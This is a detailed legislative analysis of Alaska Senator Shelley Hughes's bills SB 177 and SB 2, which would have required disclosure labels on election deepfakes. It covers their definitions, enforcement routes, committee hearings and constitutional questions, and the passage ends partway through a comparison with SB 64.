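# Shelley Hughes's Bills to Require Disclosure of Election Deepfakes in Alaska

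## The 2024 bill as introduced and its first hearing

Shelley Hughes, a Republican from Palmer, Alaska, sponsored two bills as a state senator, SB 177 in 2024 and SB 2 in 2025, to require a label on election communications containing deepfakes. Her bills define a deepfake as a realistic but false image, audio recording or video of a real person, made or altered by computer. Neither bill left the Senate. Hughes served in the Alaska House from 2012 to 2017, as Davis writes in *Beyond the Campaign* (2026), and then in the Senate. She resigned in November 2025 to run for governor full-time, according to her campaign's *Press Release 11-13-2025* (2025). The Juneau Independent reported that she had 5.58% of the vote in a preliminary count of the August 2026 primary.

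Hughes regards AI as a tool that lawmakers can neither stop nor ignore. When she filed SB 177, she told the Alaska Watchman that deepfakes were "inevitable" in the 2024 election cycle. The minutes in the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2024) record that she argued at the bill's first hearing that AI was "not inherently evil" and that the law should guard against "bad actors". She expected little from Congress and thought state legislatures were more nimble, but thought regulating AI companies would be "a fool's errand" for a state as small as Alaska. Her bill therefore covered political deepfakes and state agencies' use of AI, and did not regulate developers.

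An Alaska Senate bill gets a first reading and then goes to one or more committees. A committee can hold the bill or pass it on, sometimes as a committee substitute, a new version that replaces the original. A bill that clears its committees must still pass the full Senate and then the House before it goes to the governor. SB 177 had its first reading on 16 January 2024 and was referred to the State Affairs and Judiciary committees. State Affairs heard it on 1 February and 4 April and passed a substitute on 23 April. The last action on Open States' *SB 177* page is from the next day, when the bill moved to Judiciary with a Finance referral added. SB 2 had its first reading on 22 January 2025 and a hearing on 29 April, and FastDemocracy lists no later action.

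### Who had to label what

Section 1 of the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 177* (2024) would have added a new section, AS 15.13.093, to the chapter of Alaska law on state election campaigns. It would have required a person to attach a disclosure statement to a communication if the person "knows or reasonably should know" that it includes a deepfake depicting a candidate or political party in a manner "intended to injure the reputation" of that candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter".

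The knowledge test covers both actual knowledge ("knows") and something closer to negligence ("reasonably should know"). Under the second standard, a campaign that accepts a suspiciously convenient recording from a consultant without asking questions could have to label it, even if everyone on staff believed it was real.

The bill is less clear about whose intent counted. The phrase "in a manner intended to injure" has no subject, so it could refer to the maker of the deepfake or to the person distributing it. For example, a political group might buy airtime for a malicious fake that it believes is genuine. If the maker's intent counted, the group would still have to label the clip, provided a reasonable person would have recognised that it was fake and meant to injure. The group would not have to label it if the distributor's intent counted, because it did not intend to deceive anyone. Under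 either reading, it did not matter whether the deepfake actually injured anyone.

The words "or otherwise deceive a voter" extended the bill beyond attacks to fakes that flatter a candidate, such as a video of a candidate comforting flood victims in a village the candidate never visited. Hughes had such fakes in mind, telling the committee that a presidential candidate in Turkey had used deepfakes both to smear an opponent and to improve his own image. A fake about a ballot measure fell outside the section unless it depicted a candidate or a party.

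The definition of a deepfake worked in stages. There had to be an image, audio recording or video of an individual's appearance, conduct or spoken words, so a forged letter or a fake written quotation did not qualify. Somebody had to have made or altered it with machine learning, natural language processing or another computational technique "of similar or greater complexity". The result had to be "realistic but false". Finally, it had to meet one of two tests:

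- a reasonable person would take it to show a real individual saying or doing something that did not actually occur; or
- it gave a fundamentally different impression of the individual's appearance, conduct or words than the unaltered original would have given.

The first test suited outright fabrication, such as a cloned voice reading a script. The second suited tampering with a real recording, because it needed an original for comparison. The requirement about technique arguably excluded simple edits made with ordinary software, even one that reversed the meaning of a speech by cutting the word "not".

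The bill set the wording of the disclosure statement: "This communication has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." If the communication had an audio component, someone had to read the statement so that it was easily heard. In print or video the statement had to be "easily discernible", and in a broadcast or digital communication it had to stay on screen from beginning to end. A television advertisement would have needed both the spoken and the written version. Alaska campaigns already followed much the same rules for disclosing who paid for an advertisement. In its *Candidate Campaigns* training manual, the Alaska Public Offices Commission tells them to make the "paid for by" notice easy to hear and to keep it on screen throughout.

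However, the required disclosure did not fit the bill's definition of a deepfake well. The definition covered AI and other complex computational techniques, but the disclosure attributed every deepfake to AI. It also described the whole communication as manipulated or generated, even if the deepfake lasted three seconds in a minute-long advertisement.

### Enforcement through the campaign finance chapter

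The section contained no exemption for satire, no provision for injunctive relief (a court order to stop distributing an unlabelled deepfake) and no right for a candidate to sue. A separate part of SB 177 created civil liability, with damages, punitive damages and attorney fees, but only against the state or a state employee over government use of AI. This limit was easy to miss at the hearing because the slide that Hughes's aide Stephen Knouse showed the committee referred only to letting an "individual who suffers harm" bring a civil action.

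Section 1 also did not name a penalty. The Alaska Public Offices Commission would have enforced it as part of AS 15.13, the chapter that the Commission administers. Anyone who believes that a person has violated the chapter may complain to the Commission and request expedited treatment, according to the text of AS 15.13.380 reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw. The Commission has two days to grant or refuse the request, two more to hold a hearing and one more to act. If it finds a violation, it must order the respondent to stop or remedy it. A harmed candidate could therefore have obtained an order within about five days, without going to court.

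Hughes told the committee that her bill lacked injunctive relief, which was true of section 1. But the Commission's emergency order has a similar effect. In *Republican Governors Association v. Heather Hebdon*, the Alaska Supreme Court described such an order as "enjoining or remedying" the violation (Borghesan, 2025). It compared a case that the Commission sends back for slower investigation to one in which a court refuses a preliminary injunction and goes on to trial.

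That same case is a reason not to count on the five days. It grew out of complaints in September and October 2022 about a group supporting Governor Mike Dunleavy's re-election. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska campaign regulator delays decision on complaint against pro-Dunleavy group* (2022) reported that the Commission would not rule on the October complaint before the November vote. A subsequent dispute over subpoenas lasted until October 2025. A missing label is much easier to establish than secret coordination between a campaign and its donors, but whether a clip is fake and what its maker intended may not be. If the respondent argued that the law was unconstitutional, the Commission could also ask the attorney general to take the matter to superior court, which would take longer still.

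The general civil penalty for violating the chapter is at most $50 a day, plus the Commission's costs and reasonable attorney fees, according to FindLaw's text of AS 15.13.390. The sponsor of an unlabelled advertisement that ran for the last ten days of a campaign would therefore have faced at most $500 in civil penalties. If the Commission had not finished with a complaint after 90 days, the complainant could go to superior court, but the election would usually be over by then, and the court could award only the same civil penalty.

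The criminal penalties were more of a threat. Under *Alaska Statutes § 15.56.012 Campaign misconduct in the first degree*, knowingly violating the chapter is generally a class A misdemeanor, while *Alaska Statutes § 15.56.016 Campaign misconduct in the third degree* makes any violation a lesser offense. Under the bill's knowledge test, people who knew could therefore have faced different charges from people who merely should have known. Some of the same conduct was already a crime under *Alaska Statutes § 15.56.014 Campaign misconduct in the second degree*, which forbids communications that the speaker knows to be false and that a reasonable person would think damaging to a candidate's reputation for honesty or integrity. SB 177 added a duty on people who merely should have known, and it covered deceptions that damage nobody's reputation.

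The bill took on the chapter's definitions as well as its penalties, and the definitions narrowed it considerably. AS 15.13 defines a "communication" as an announcement or advertisement in print or broadcast media, on the Internet or in a mass mailing. It excludes anything that costs $500 or less if the person placing it is an individual or a "nongroup entity" (roughly, a nonprofit that exists to influence elections). Someone who made a deepfake of a state senator at home and posted it for free would apparently not have had to label it, however many people saw it. That is a large exception because the tools are so cheap, and nobody raised it at the hearing. The April rewrite, the Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 177(STA)* (2024), moved the section to AS 15.80.

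### The hearing of 1 February 2024

Senator Scott Kawasaki chaired the State Affairs hearing. Knouse listed recent deepfakes from New Hampshire, Turkey and Slovakia, and he and Hughes played some of their own, including one that put senators' faces on Star Wars characters and one of Hughes as Queen Elizabeth II. Hughes said she had deliberately kept them unconvincing so that they would not circulate. She called the bill a work in progress. The four outside witnesses had all been invited and broadly supported the bill, so the objections were mostly friendly.

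Kawasaki first asked whether Photoshop filters would make a picture a deepfake, since they also use computational processing to alter how a person looks. Spense Purnell of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, acknowledged the problem, saying that he thought the phrase about computational techniques was too broad and that even a search engine or a spellchecker might count as AI. Hughes, by contrast, wanted the law to be technology-neutral and suggested that it could also cover manually produced or photoshopped fakes.

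Purnell conceded more than he needed to. A spellchecker might meet the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which applied to state agencies, but it does not produce a false image of anyone. Photoshop could meet the requirement about technique, but a filter that smooths a candidate's skin would count only if it left a "fundamentally different" impression and someone intended it to injure or deceive. A harder case would be a portrait that makes an elderly candidate look twenty years younger, which might well qualify.

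Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, thought the bill should require a warning that media is deceptive instead of one about AI, because voters need to know about the deception. He considered such a warning more informative and less stigmatizing. He would have made it unlawful for campaigns and political organizations to knowingly distribute materially deceptive media without clear disclosure, while allowing beneficial uses to which the candidate consents, such as a simple video edit. His approach would also have removed the mismatch between the bill's definition and its label. However, the word "knowingly" would excuse a campaign that deliberately avoided finding out where its recording came from.

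Senator Bill Wielechowski questioned what would trigger the label. He understood the bill to require a disclaimer only where a deepfake injures the reputation of a candidate or party. He thought that test could be subjective and asked whether a direct disclaimer would be better policy. His question addressed the main difficulty in the bill, but he had overlooked the words "or otherwise deceive a voter". He also spoke of actual injury, while the bill's test was intended injury, which courts are used to deciding.

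Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, had just told the committee that laws of this kind face three free-speech complaints under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The first is vagueness, because people who cannot tell what the law requires keep quiet to be safe. The second is content discrimination, which means treating speech differently according to its subject or message, as a rule about all campaign advertisements does. The third is viewpoint discrimination, a more serious form of content discrimination in which the law burdens only one side of an argument, as a rule about advertisements that criticise candidates does.

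Persily answered that SB 177 required a disclaimer and banned nothing. He pointed to *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations but upheld disclaimer requirements. The Court reasoned that a disclaimer may burden speech but does not stop anyone from speaking. The government still has to show that the requirement is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, but that is easier than defending a ban.

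*Citizens United* supports Hughes's bill but does not settle whether its disclosure requirement is constitutional. The disclaimers in that case told viewers who was responsible for an advertisement, while Hughes's bill would have made speakers state that their own message was manipulated, and the requirement depended on the message's purpose. Courts have since ruled on several states' deepfake laws, with mixed results for disclosure rules.

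Persily told Wielechowski that the narrower disclaimer was more likely to survive in court, because a label on everything that AI has touched would cover most of the Internet and people would stop noticing it. But a narrower bill invites a charge of viewpoint discrimination. If only injurious deepfakes need a label, a candidate's opponents must label a deepfake of her accepting a bribe, while her supporters need not label one of her pulling a child from a river. Persily suggested avoiding the charge by widening the focus to political communications generally. The law would then burden more speech, much of it harmless, and the state would have more to justify.

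As introduced, SB 177 fell somewhat awkwardly between these positions. The phrase "otherwise deceive a voter" covered the river rescue, which weakened the viewpoint objection. It is also the vaguest phrase in the section, since much campaign advertising is meant to leave voters with a false impression of somebody. Persily advised legislators to borrow the reckless disregard standard from libel law if they preferred to focus on reputation. Under that standard, speakers are liable for a falsehood only if they knew it was false or ignored serious doubts about it, which is harder to prove than "reasonably should know". Alaska already used the standard in a neighbouring statute on false statements in campaign calls, reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 15.13.095. False statements in telephone polling and calls to convince* (2021).

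Robert Weissman, president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, was the most insistent that Alaska should act quickly. He thought disclosure was the right approach under the First Amendment and asked for stronger enforcement, a right to injunctive relief and an explicit exemption for satire. The definition already gave satirists some protection, because a crude fake like Hughes's Queen Elizabeth is not "realistic". But political satire is often intended to injure a reputation, and if an impersonation were skilled enough that some viewers would take it for real, the comedian would have to run a disclaimer through the whole clip. Weissman argued that candidates have every incentive to seek an injunction quickly. Hughes agreed that injunctive relief was important but doubted how much it could do, since people might already have copied and shared a video by the time a court ordered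 its removal.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Kawasaki ended with the example of automated calls that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, shortly before the state's presidential primary. In the calls, an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Kawasaki said that the caller sounded like Biden but never clearly claimed to be him, and that legislation in Alaska would not have penalized or prevented the call.

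The recording would have met the bill's definition even without naming Biden, because it was made with voice-cloning software and a reasonable listener would believe he was saying something he never said. The call also did not need to harm Biden's reputation, since the phrase "otherwise deceive a voter" naturally covers an attempt to trick people into staying at home. A defence lawyer could argue that "otherwise" limits the phrase to falsehoods about a candidate's character, but the text does not require that reading.

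Kawasaki was nonetheless right about the result, because Biden was not a "candidate". AS 15.13 defines a candidate as someone running for governor, lieutenant governor, the legislature, municipal office, judicial retention or a constitutional convention. FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 15. Elections § 15.13.010. Applicability* lists the elections the chapter covers, which do not include federal ones. The state could perhaps have argued that a fake Biden depicts the Democratic Party, but that argument would have been weak. The statutory definition of "communication" also does not mention telephones, but the Commission interprets it broadly. *Alaska Regulations § 2 AAC 50.306 Identification of political communication* applies the "paid for by" rules to automated calls.

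If the voice were instead that of a candidate for governor of Alaska, and a political group paid for the calls, the bill would probably have applied. It would also have filled a gap in Alaska's existing laws on campaign calls. Those laws, including the crime of telephone campaign misconduct that FindLaw reproduces, concern false statements about a candidate, and a cloned voice that tells supporters to stay home may not make any statement about the candidate. Still, the bill would only have required the group to read out a disclosure statement. Because the statement would have ruined the deception, anyone serious about deceiving voters would have left it out and risked the penalties.

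Weissman told Kawasaki that the New Hampshire call was illegal even without a deepfake law, because that state prohibits dissuading people from voting. He believed Alaska did too. He suggested adding a provision specifically on deepfakes that deter or mislead voters. Kawasaki then held the bill in committee.

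## The April 2024 committee rewrite

Hughes brought the State Affairs Committee a new draft of SB 177 on 4 April 2024, and the committee adopted it as its working version. On 23 April, the committee adopted a further revision and sent the bill to Judiciary. The table compares the deepfake section as introduced with the version in the committee substitute, which the Alaska State Legislature published on 24 April.

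| | Original bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Alaska law | AS 15.13, on campaign finance | AS 15.80, with the election title's general definitions |
| Deepfakes covered | Those depicting a candidate or party, with intent to injure or deceive | Those relating to a candidate or proposition, whatever the intent |
| Technique | Machine learning or something "of similar or greater complexity" | Machine learning or any other computational technique |
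| Who must label | A person who knows or should know of the deepfake | A person who makes the communication or hires its maker, with the same knowledge test |
| Label | 10 words, naming AI | 14 words, adding "or by another means" |
| Reading aloud | Anything with sound | Audio-only messages, at the start, at the end and every two minutes if longer than two minutes |
| Removing the label | No rule | Prohibited |
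| Remedies | Commission orders and the chapter's penalties | Private suits for damages, full attorney fees or an injunction |
| Exemptions | None | Satire and parody, some newscasts, paid broadcasters |

### Which deepfakes needed a label

The biggest change was to drop the intent test. According to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes of 4 April, Hughes explained that candidates could use deepfakes to harm their opponents or to improve their own images, for instance by falsely claiming awards, and that the new version covered both. She said the earlier version covered only attacks, overlooking its wording about deceiving voters. Still, the new text was simpler to apply, because nobody would have had to prove a deepfake maker's intent. It also followed Persily's February advice to widen the bill's focus.

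A drawback of the substitute was that it also covered harmless deepfakes. For example, a candidate for governor might use voice-cloning software to deliver her own speech in Yup'ik, a language she does not speak. The recording would be a deepfake because a reasonable listener would think she had spoken the words. Under the original bill, she could have answered that she did not mean to deceive anyone, but the substitute would have required a label even though she had consented to the use of her own voice.

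Hughes told the committee that the bill had to address ballot propositions. The minutes give no reason for dropping political parties. The substitute took its definition of "proposition" from AS 15.13.065(c). According to FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 15. Elections § 15.13.065. Contributions* (2025), that definition covers items such as public debt, advisory questions and the incorporation of a municipality, in addition to the usual initiatives, referendums and constitutional amendments. It does not include recalls, and the title-wide definitions that FindLaw reproduces class the recall of a state official as a "question", a separate term. A fake video of a state senator taking a bribe, made for a recall campaign, would therefore apparently have needed no label unless the senator was also running for office.

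Under the substitute, a deepfake no longer had to depict a candidate but only had to relate to one. A fabricated video of a fisheries biologist condemning a mining initiative would have qualified.

Kawasaki's February question about Photoshop seems to have had some effect. The substitute dropped the words "of similar or greater complexity", so the definition now covered ordinary editing software and simple edits such as cutting "not" out of a speech. Neither summary of changes that Knouse read to the committee mentions this deletion. Both cover the label's new ending, "or by another means", which Knouse explained in the first summary as a way to include content not made with AI. These changes brought the bill close to the technology-neutral law Hughes had wanted, although the definition would still have excluded an impressionist's unedited recording because no computer produced the deception.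 The new label was accurate for every deepfake the bill covered, but it told voters little and did not include the warning Castro had suggested, that the media is deceptive.

On 4 April Kawasaki also asked about advertisements with entirely artificial people, such as a crowd of invented supporters. Hughes replied that the definition covered only real people and that the bill would need an addition to cover his example, though she thought an invented person with a name might count. The text is less clear than she suggested, because the test is whether the clip "appears to a reasonable person to depict a real individual", and a convincing invented person does appear to be real. The published substitute does not clarify this.

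The move to AS 15.80 widened the bill further, perhaps by accident. The campaign finance chapter's definition of "communication", which FindLaw shows excludes items that cost an individual $500 or less, no longer applied. The substitute instead defined an election-related communication as one that directly or indirectly identifies a candidate or proposition and reaches voters who can vote on it. Someone who made a deepfake at home and posted it for free would now have had to label it, at any time of year. The chapter's narrow definition of "candidate" no longer applied either. The list of definitions for the whole title does not define the word, but uses it for people running for president and Congress. A court could well have applied the section to them, in which case a fake Biden call to Alaskans before a November election would have needed the label.

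### Duties and remedies

The duty to label fell on anyone who made an election-related communication or hired someone else to make it, if that person knew or reasonably should have known that it included a deepfake. Hughes gave the example of a candidate who asks a marketing company for a deepfake to mislead voters. Both the candidate and the company would be accountable.

Under the substitute, people who only reshared a deepfake, however often, had no duty to label it, because they had neither made the communication nor paid for it. The original bill was arguably broader, since it required any person who knew about the deepfake to include the statement. The substitute did forbid anyone to remove a label, so a supporter who cropped the label off a video before reposting it would have broken the law. Some limit on the duty is sensible, because most people who share a clip cannot tell whether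 it is real. However, this limit also protected people who knowingly spread a fake through an organised network of accounts.

A candidate who suffered damages from a violation could sue for those damages or for an injunction against distributing the communication. So could a proposition group, meaning a person or group registered with the Alaska Public Offices Commission to spend money for or against a proposition. The violator would also owe "full reasonable attorney fees", whereas Alaska courts ordinarily award the winner of a lawsuit only part of its fees. The candidate would first have to prove damages, which is difficult in an election.

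The right to sue did not depend on being the person in the deepfake. A candidate could have sued a rival over a flattering fake of the rival, which is probably the only way anyone would have enforced the rule against such fakes. The biologist in the mining video could not have sued under the section, even though the video made her appear to say things she had not said. She would have had to rely on other law, such as defamation. The opposing campaign could have sued under the section if it had registered.

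Weissman had asked in February for injunctive relief and a satire exemption, and the substitute contained both. Much of its new language closely matches Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, including the rules on when the label must be read aloud and most of the newscast exemption. The drafters probably worked from that text or from another state's version of it, but they left out some of its limits. The model law applies only within 90 days of an election and only to deepfakes made with intent to injure or deceive, and it lets only the depicted candidate seek an injunction.

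### Who decides what is satire

Senator Kelly Merrick asked on 4 April how anyone would determine what counted as satire and how the state would enforce the law. Hughes answered that such issues would likely go to the Alaska Public Offices Commission, because the proposal fell under a section of law related to the commission. That was true of the bill she had introduced in January, but Knouse had just told the committee that the new draft moved the provision out of AS 15.13.

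The Commission can act only under the laws that name it. The complaint procedure that FindLaw reproduces, including emergency hearings and stop orders, covers violations of "this chapter", meaning AS 15.13. FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 15. Elections § 15.13.030. Duties of the commission* (2025) ties the Commission's investigations and regulations to that chapter and to the laws on lobbying and officials' financial disclosures. *Alaska Regulations § 2 AAC 50.870 Complaints* lets people complain about much the same group of laws. None of these provisions mentions AS 15.80. The civil penalties that FindLaw (2025) sets out and the misdemeanor charges are also for violations of AS 15.13, so neither would have applied to violations of AS 15.80.

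Under the substitute, enforcement depended on private lawsuits. A candidate attacked ten days before an election could no longer have sought an order from the Commission within about five days. She could have asked a judge for an emergency order, which can come quickly, but she would have needed a lawyer and evidence of damages. The substitute also left ordinary voters who recognised a fake with no recourse, though they could have complained to the Commission under the original bill. The committee could have kept both routes open by adding a short cross-reference giving the Commission authority over the new section, but the minutes do not record anyone proposing one.

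A judge would therefore have decided what was satire. Hughes said the bill did not define the word because courts rely on a general understanding of it, usually what a reasonable person would see as satire or comedy. She was open to adding a definition. Under her test, the exemption would have added little to the protection that the bill's definition of a deepfake already gave obvious jokes. The outcome for a comedian with a convincing impersonation would have depended on whether the judge considered the whole programme or just the clip.

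### Newscasts and paid broadcasters

Senator Jesse Bjorkman raised the Alaska Broadcasters Association's concern that stations might be liable for commercials or news stories containing deepfakes. The substitute let radio, television, cable and satellite providers air a deepfake in a newscast, interview, documentary or live coverage if the broadcast clearly acknowledged questions about the deepfake's authenticity. Without this exemption, a station that exposed a fake would have had to label its entire report as manipulated.

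Newspapers and news websites had no such protection in the final text. According to Knouse's summary, the 4 April draft exempted publications that followed the statement requirements for their medium. The 23 April revision deleted one of the draft's exemption paragraphs, and the published version mentions only broadcast, cable and satellite providers. On a literal reading, a newspaper that posted a video debunking a deepfake of a candidate would have had to label its own video as manipulated. Public Citizen's model law exempts newspapers, magazines and websites that clearly state that the media is inaccurate.

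The exemption for paid advertising changed more visibly. The 4 April draft, like the model law, exempted stations only if they had made a good-faith effort to establish that an advertisement did not contain a deepfake. Hughes told Bjorkman that the intent was to hold creators responsible, not broadcasters or other platforms. Later in the same meeting, David Edmonson of TechNet, a technology trade group, testified on a separate AI bill that liability should rest solely with the person who creates and distributes false content to mislead. By 23 April the good-faith condition was gone, and the section no longer applied to anyone "paid to broadcast an election-related communication made by another person".

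Kawasaki objected that a company could know an advertisement was fake, take the money and broadcast it anyway, according to the Alaska State Legislature's draft minutes of 23 April. Knouse replied that any lawsuit would be against the creator. Hughes added that placing the onus on the creator was the best approach and that she did not believe a broadcaster would want to run a known deepfake.

She may be right about most stations, in which case there would be few violations, but that does not justify exempting a station that does know. The committee could have met Kawasaki's objection by keeping liability for actual knowledge and dropping the duty to investigate, so that a small station would not have to examine every advertisement. The law would still have needed an exception for some candidates' own advertisements because, as the model law recognises, federal law can require stations to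 carry them.

The exemption probably mattered less for damages than the exchange implied. A station that merely airs a finished advertisement has not made it or hired its maker, so the basic duty would not have applied to it anyway. But because the whole section did not apply to paid broadcasters, a candidate could not have used it to get an injunction against the station and would have had to pursue the advertiser. That would be harder if the advertiser were a newly formed group with a post office box in another state than if it were a known campaign in Anchorage.

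### How much of a radio advertisement the label would take

Read at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, the 14-word label takes 5.6 seconds. A 30-second radio advertisement would have had to include it at the beginning and the end, which would have taken about 11 seconds, or 37% of the time, and left 47 of the script's 75 words for the message. The original bill's 10-word label, read once, would have taken 4 seconds.

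The required readings would have taken up a smaller share of longer recordings. A five-minute message would have needed at least four, for example at the start, after two minutes, after four minutes and at the end. Together they would have lasted about 22 seconds, or 7% of the recording. Television advertisers would have done better than under the original bill, because the substitute required a spoken label only in communications that "consist only of audio". They could have used on-screen text and kept all their speaking time.

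Repeating the label helps radio listeners who tune in late. If an advertisement fakes an opponent's confession, 11 seconds of warning is not excessive. But the candidate with the Yup'ik recording would also have had to give up more than a third of her advertisement, and to open it by telling listeners that it had been manipulated. She might reasonably have decided not to run it. Dropping the intent test while lengthening the label would have left the state defending a heavier burden on more harmless speech, and courts consider how much of a message a compulsory label displaces. A single short reading at the start would have been easier to defend.

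### The end of SB 177

Two members of the public testified on 23 April, both in favour, and the committee moved the bill out without objection. For the committee's report the next day, Open States lists Wielechowski and Bjorkman as recommending "do pass", Merrick as making no recommendation and Kawasaki as recommending that the Senate amend the bill. It does not list the fifth member, Matt Claman, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, where the bill went next. Hughes had said on 4 April that the provisions on litigation needed more work and that Judiciary was the right place for that work.

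The Senate also added a referral to Finance, to follow Judiciary, probably because of the bill's rules for state agencies. The State of Alaska's *Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated the cost to the state's Office of Information Technology at about $2.7 million a year for staff, plus $2.6 million for services in the first year. Hughes had told the committee in February that limiting these rules to generative AI would greatly reduce the cost, and the substitute narrowed several of them in that way. The deepfake section required nothing of that office, but it would have had to wait for the same Finance hearing because it was in the same bill.

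SB 177 did not advance. On 13 May, the Senate Judiciary Committee had one bill on its calendar, a House bill on deepfakes in defamation and elections, and moved it out of committee (Alaska State Legislature, *Senate Judiciary Standing Committee*, 2024). Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists SB 177 as having failed that month.

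## The 2025 bill, the competing Alaska bills and the 2026 veto

Hughes's second bill had almost the same deepfake section as the rewritten SB 177, and it still had no intent test. Section 1 of the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2025) kept the 14-word label, the definition of a deepfake, the duty on people who make a communication or hire someone to make it, and the right of candidates and proposition groups to sue.

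Her office's papers on the bill did not always match its text. In *SB 2 Artificial Intelligence Act*, Hughes (2025) wrote that the bill would inform Alaskans of campaign information altered "with the intention to mislead", but it would have required a label regardless of intent. In February 2025 she still called deepfakes inevitable in "the 2024 election cycle", so her staff probably reused the statement from SB 177. In *SB 2 An Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, Hughes (2025) listed an exemption for certain publications, but SB 2 contains no such exemption.

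### The exemption for paid broadcasts

Under the rewritten SB 177, the section did not apply to a person paid to broadcast someone else's election-related communication. Under SB 2, it does not apply to "a deepfake that is" broadcast by such a person. This change could have undone much of the section because it exempts the deepfake itself rather than the broadcaster.

Suppose a political group fabricates a candidate's confession and pays an Anchorage television station to air it. Under the rewritten SB 177, the group had to label the advertisement and the station had no duties. On a literal reading of SB 2, nobody had to label it, not even the group. One paid airing might also have exempted the same clip from labeling everywhere else, so the group could have bought one cheap slot and then posted the video online without a label.

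Hughes plainly did not want this, since she had told the committee in 2024 that the law should hold creators responsible instead of broadcasters. The literal reading also fits poorly with the rest of the section, which requires the label to stay on screen throughout a "broadcast, cable, satellite" communication. Stations usually charge for political advertisements, so under that reading the rule would have applied to very little. A court would have had good reason to read the exemption as protecting only the station. Still, a defendant facing damages and full attorney fees would have argued for the literal reading, and the dispute could easily have outlasted the campaign. The drafters probably caused the problem by gathering three exemptions under one opening phrase. They could have fixed it by restoring the earlier wording, but nobody mentioned it at the bill's only hearing.

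### The hearing of 29 April 2025

By 2025 Hughes described the danger more cautiously. According to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes, she told the State Affairs Committee that deepfakes had disrupted elections abroad in 2024, but research in the United States found they had spread misinformation without changing outcomes. She also said that 52 percent of Americans struggle to tell fact from fiction in election news, and that 25 to 50 percent of deepfakes aim to mislead. The minutes give no source for either figure.

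The first figure concerns election news in general and is weak evidence about deepfakes. The second, if correct, counts against the wording of her own bill. It implies that at least half of deepfakes are not meant to mislead anyone, yet SB 2 would have required a label on any deepfake that related to a candidate or proposition, unless it was satire or fell under another exemption.

Nate Persily, the Stanford law professor who had testified on SB 177, agreed that recent elections showed "little actual use of deepfakes to sway voters". He thought the greater danger was that people would stop trusting authentic media, because they were getting better at spotting falsehoods but worse at recognising the truth. When Kawasaki asked about penalties, Persily replied that a blanket ban on AI in communications would be unconstitutionally broad, but that courts had accepted disclosure rules, as in *Citizens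 United*. He considered libel law less practical because public figures must meet the reckless disregard standard.

Persily told Kawasaki that repeatedly warning people about online content can lead them to distrust accurate information too. This concern applies to the bill because it relies on warnings. For example, a voter who hears that a candidate's translated speech "has been manipulated" has a reason to doubt words that the candidate meant.

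Kawasaki feared that people would ignore disclosures if everything carried one. Spence Purnell, by then at the R Street Institute, another think tank, expected many campaigns to add the statement to avoid liability, which would weaken its effect. He did not think this a bad outcome, but put more faith in teaching people to evaluate what they see. Daniel Castro said that some states had already written poor definitions and ended up with ineffective labels, and that such rules bind legitimate campaigns but not foreign bad actors. The hearing slides, *Senate Bill 2* (Hughes and Preston, 2025), included among their examples a video from a Russian disinformation campaign that accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

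SB 2 gave campaigns some reason to over-label, because leaving out a required label risked a lawsuit and adding an unnecessary one carried no penalty. An unnecessary label would have made an honest advertisement look dishonest, but on television it would have taken up no speaking time. Over-labelling would therefore probably have been worst on television, where the label was easiest to overlook. The minutes mention no study of how viewers respond to such labels, although the bill's value depended on that response.

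At a committee briefing on 6 February 2025, Kawasaki had asked how to separate harmless alterations from harmful ones. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen answered that the difference depended on intent and on whether the viewer gets a fundamentally false impression, so removing a mole would not count. She also recommended covering only people who knowingly circulate a deepfake, usually within a set period before an election. SB 2's definition included a similar test of the viewer's impression, but the bill had no intent test or time limit, and it also covered people who did not know of the deepfake but should have.

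Hughes told Kawasaki that she wanted the bill narrowly focused on deceptive uses, and mentioned translating candidates' speeches as a good use of AI. When she restated the definition, she said a deepfake had to show a real person doing something that never happened and also leave a fundamentally different impression of that person. The bill joins these two tests with "or", so it would have required a label on a faithful translation in a candidate's cloned voice, though her spoken definition would not have.

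### Why the committee held SB 2

No senator at the hearing opposed the bill. Kawasaki put its cost at $5.6 million for operations and $2.5 million for contractual services, and said the Finance Committee would have to review it before Judiciary did. The second sum may be part of the first, since the estimate for SB 177 had totaled about $5.3 million in its first year. Hughes thought the high cost was unnecessary because responsible use of AI should save work. Senator Elvi Gray-Jackson offered to help reduce the cost, and Kawasaki said he would work with Hughes to speed up the bill.

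As with SB 177, the cost came from the rules for state agencies. A 2024 House bill that dealt only with deepfakes, and also relied on private lawsuits, had a fiscal note of zero. Hughes could have avoided the delay by putting the deepfake section in a separate bill.

Hughes said SB 2 had been the only legislation on political deepfakes when it was first drafted, but that other bills now covered them, so the committee might want to remove her section. Her account fits SB 177 better than SB 2, because a rival bill had its first reading on the same day as SB 2. The committee had heard that rival bill minutes earlier, and it held both. The Alaska State Legislature's *Bill History/Action for Legislature* (2025) lists two letters supporting SB 2 among the documents for a meeting on 13 May, but no second hearing.

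### Mike Cronk's bills

Senator Mike Cronk, a Republican, introduced the rival bill, SB 33. It revived HB 358, which he had introduced as a member of the House in February 2024, five weeks after SB 177. HB 358 passed the House and cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, getting further than either of Hughes's bills.

The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 33* (2025) made defamation by synthetic media, the bill's term for deepfakes, defamation per se, so that a court would presume harm to the victim's reputation. It also prohibited knowingly using unlabelled synthetic media in campaign material. Hughes's bills had no provision similar to the defamation measure.

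Cronk's election measure also went into SB 64, a large election bill from the Senate Rules Committee, which Bill Wielechowski chaired. The table compares SB 2 with the version in the Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 64(FIN) am* (2025).

| | SB 2 | SB 64, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Any computational technique | Artificial intelligence |
| Test for a fake | Appears real, or differs fundamentally from the original | Appears real, and differs materially from the original |
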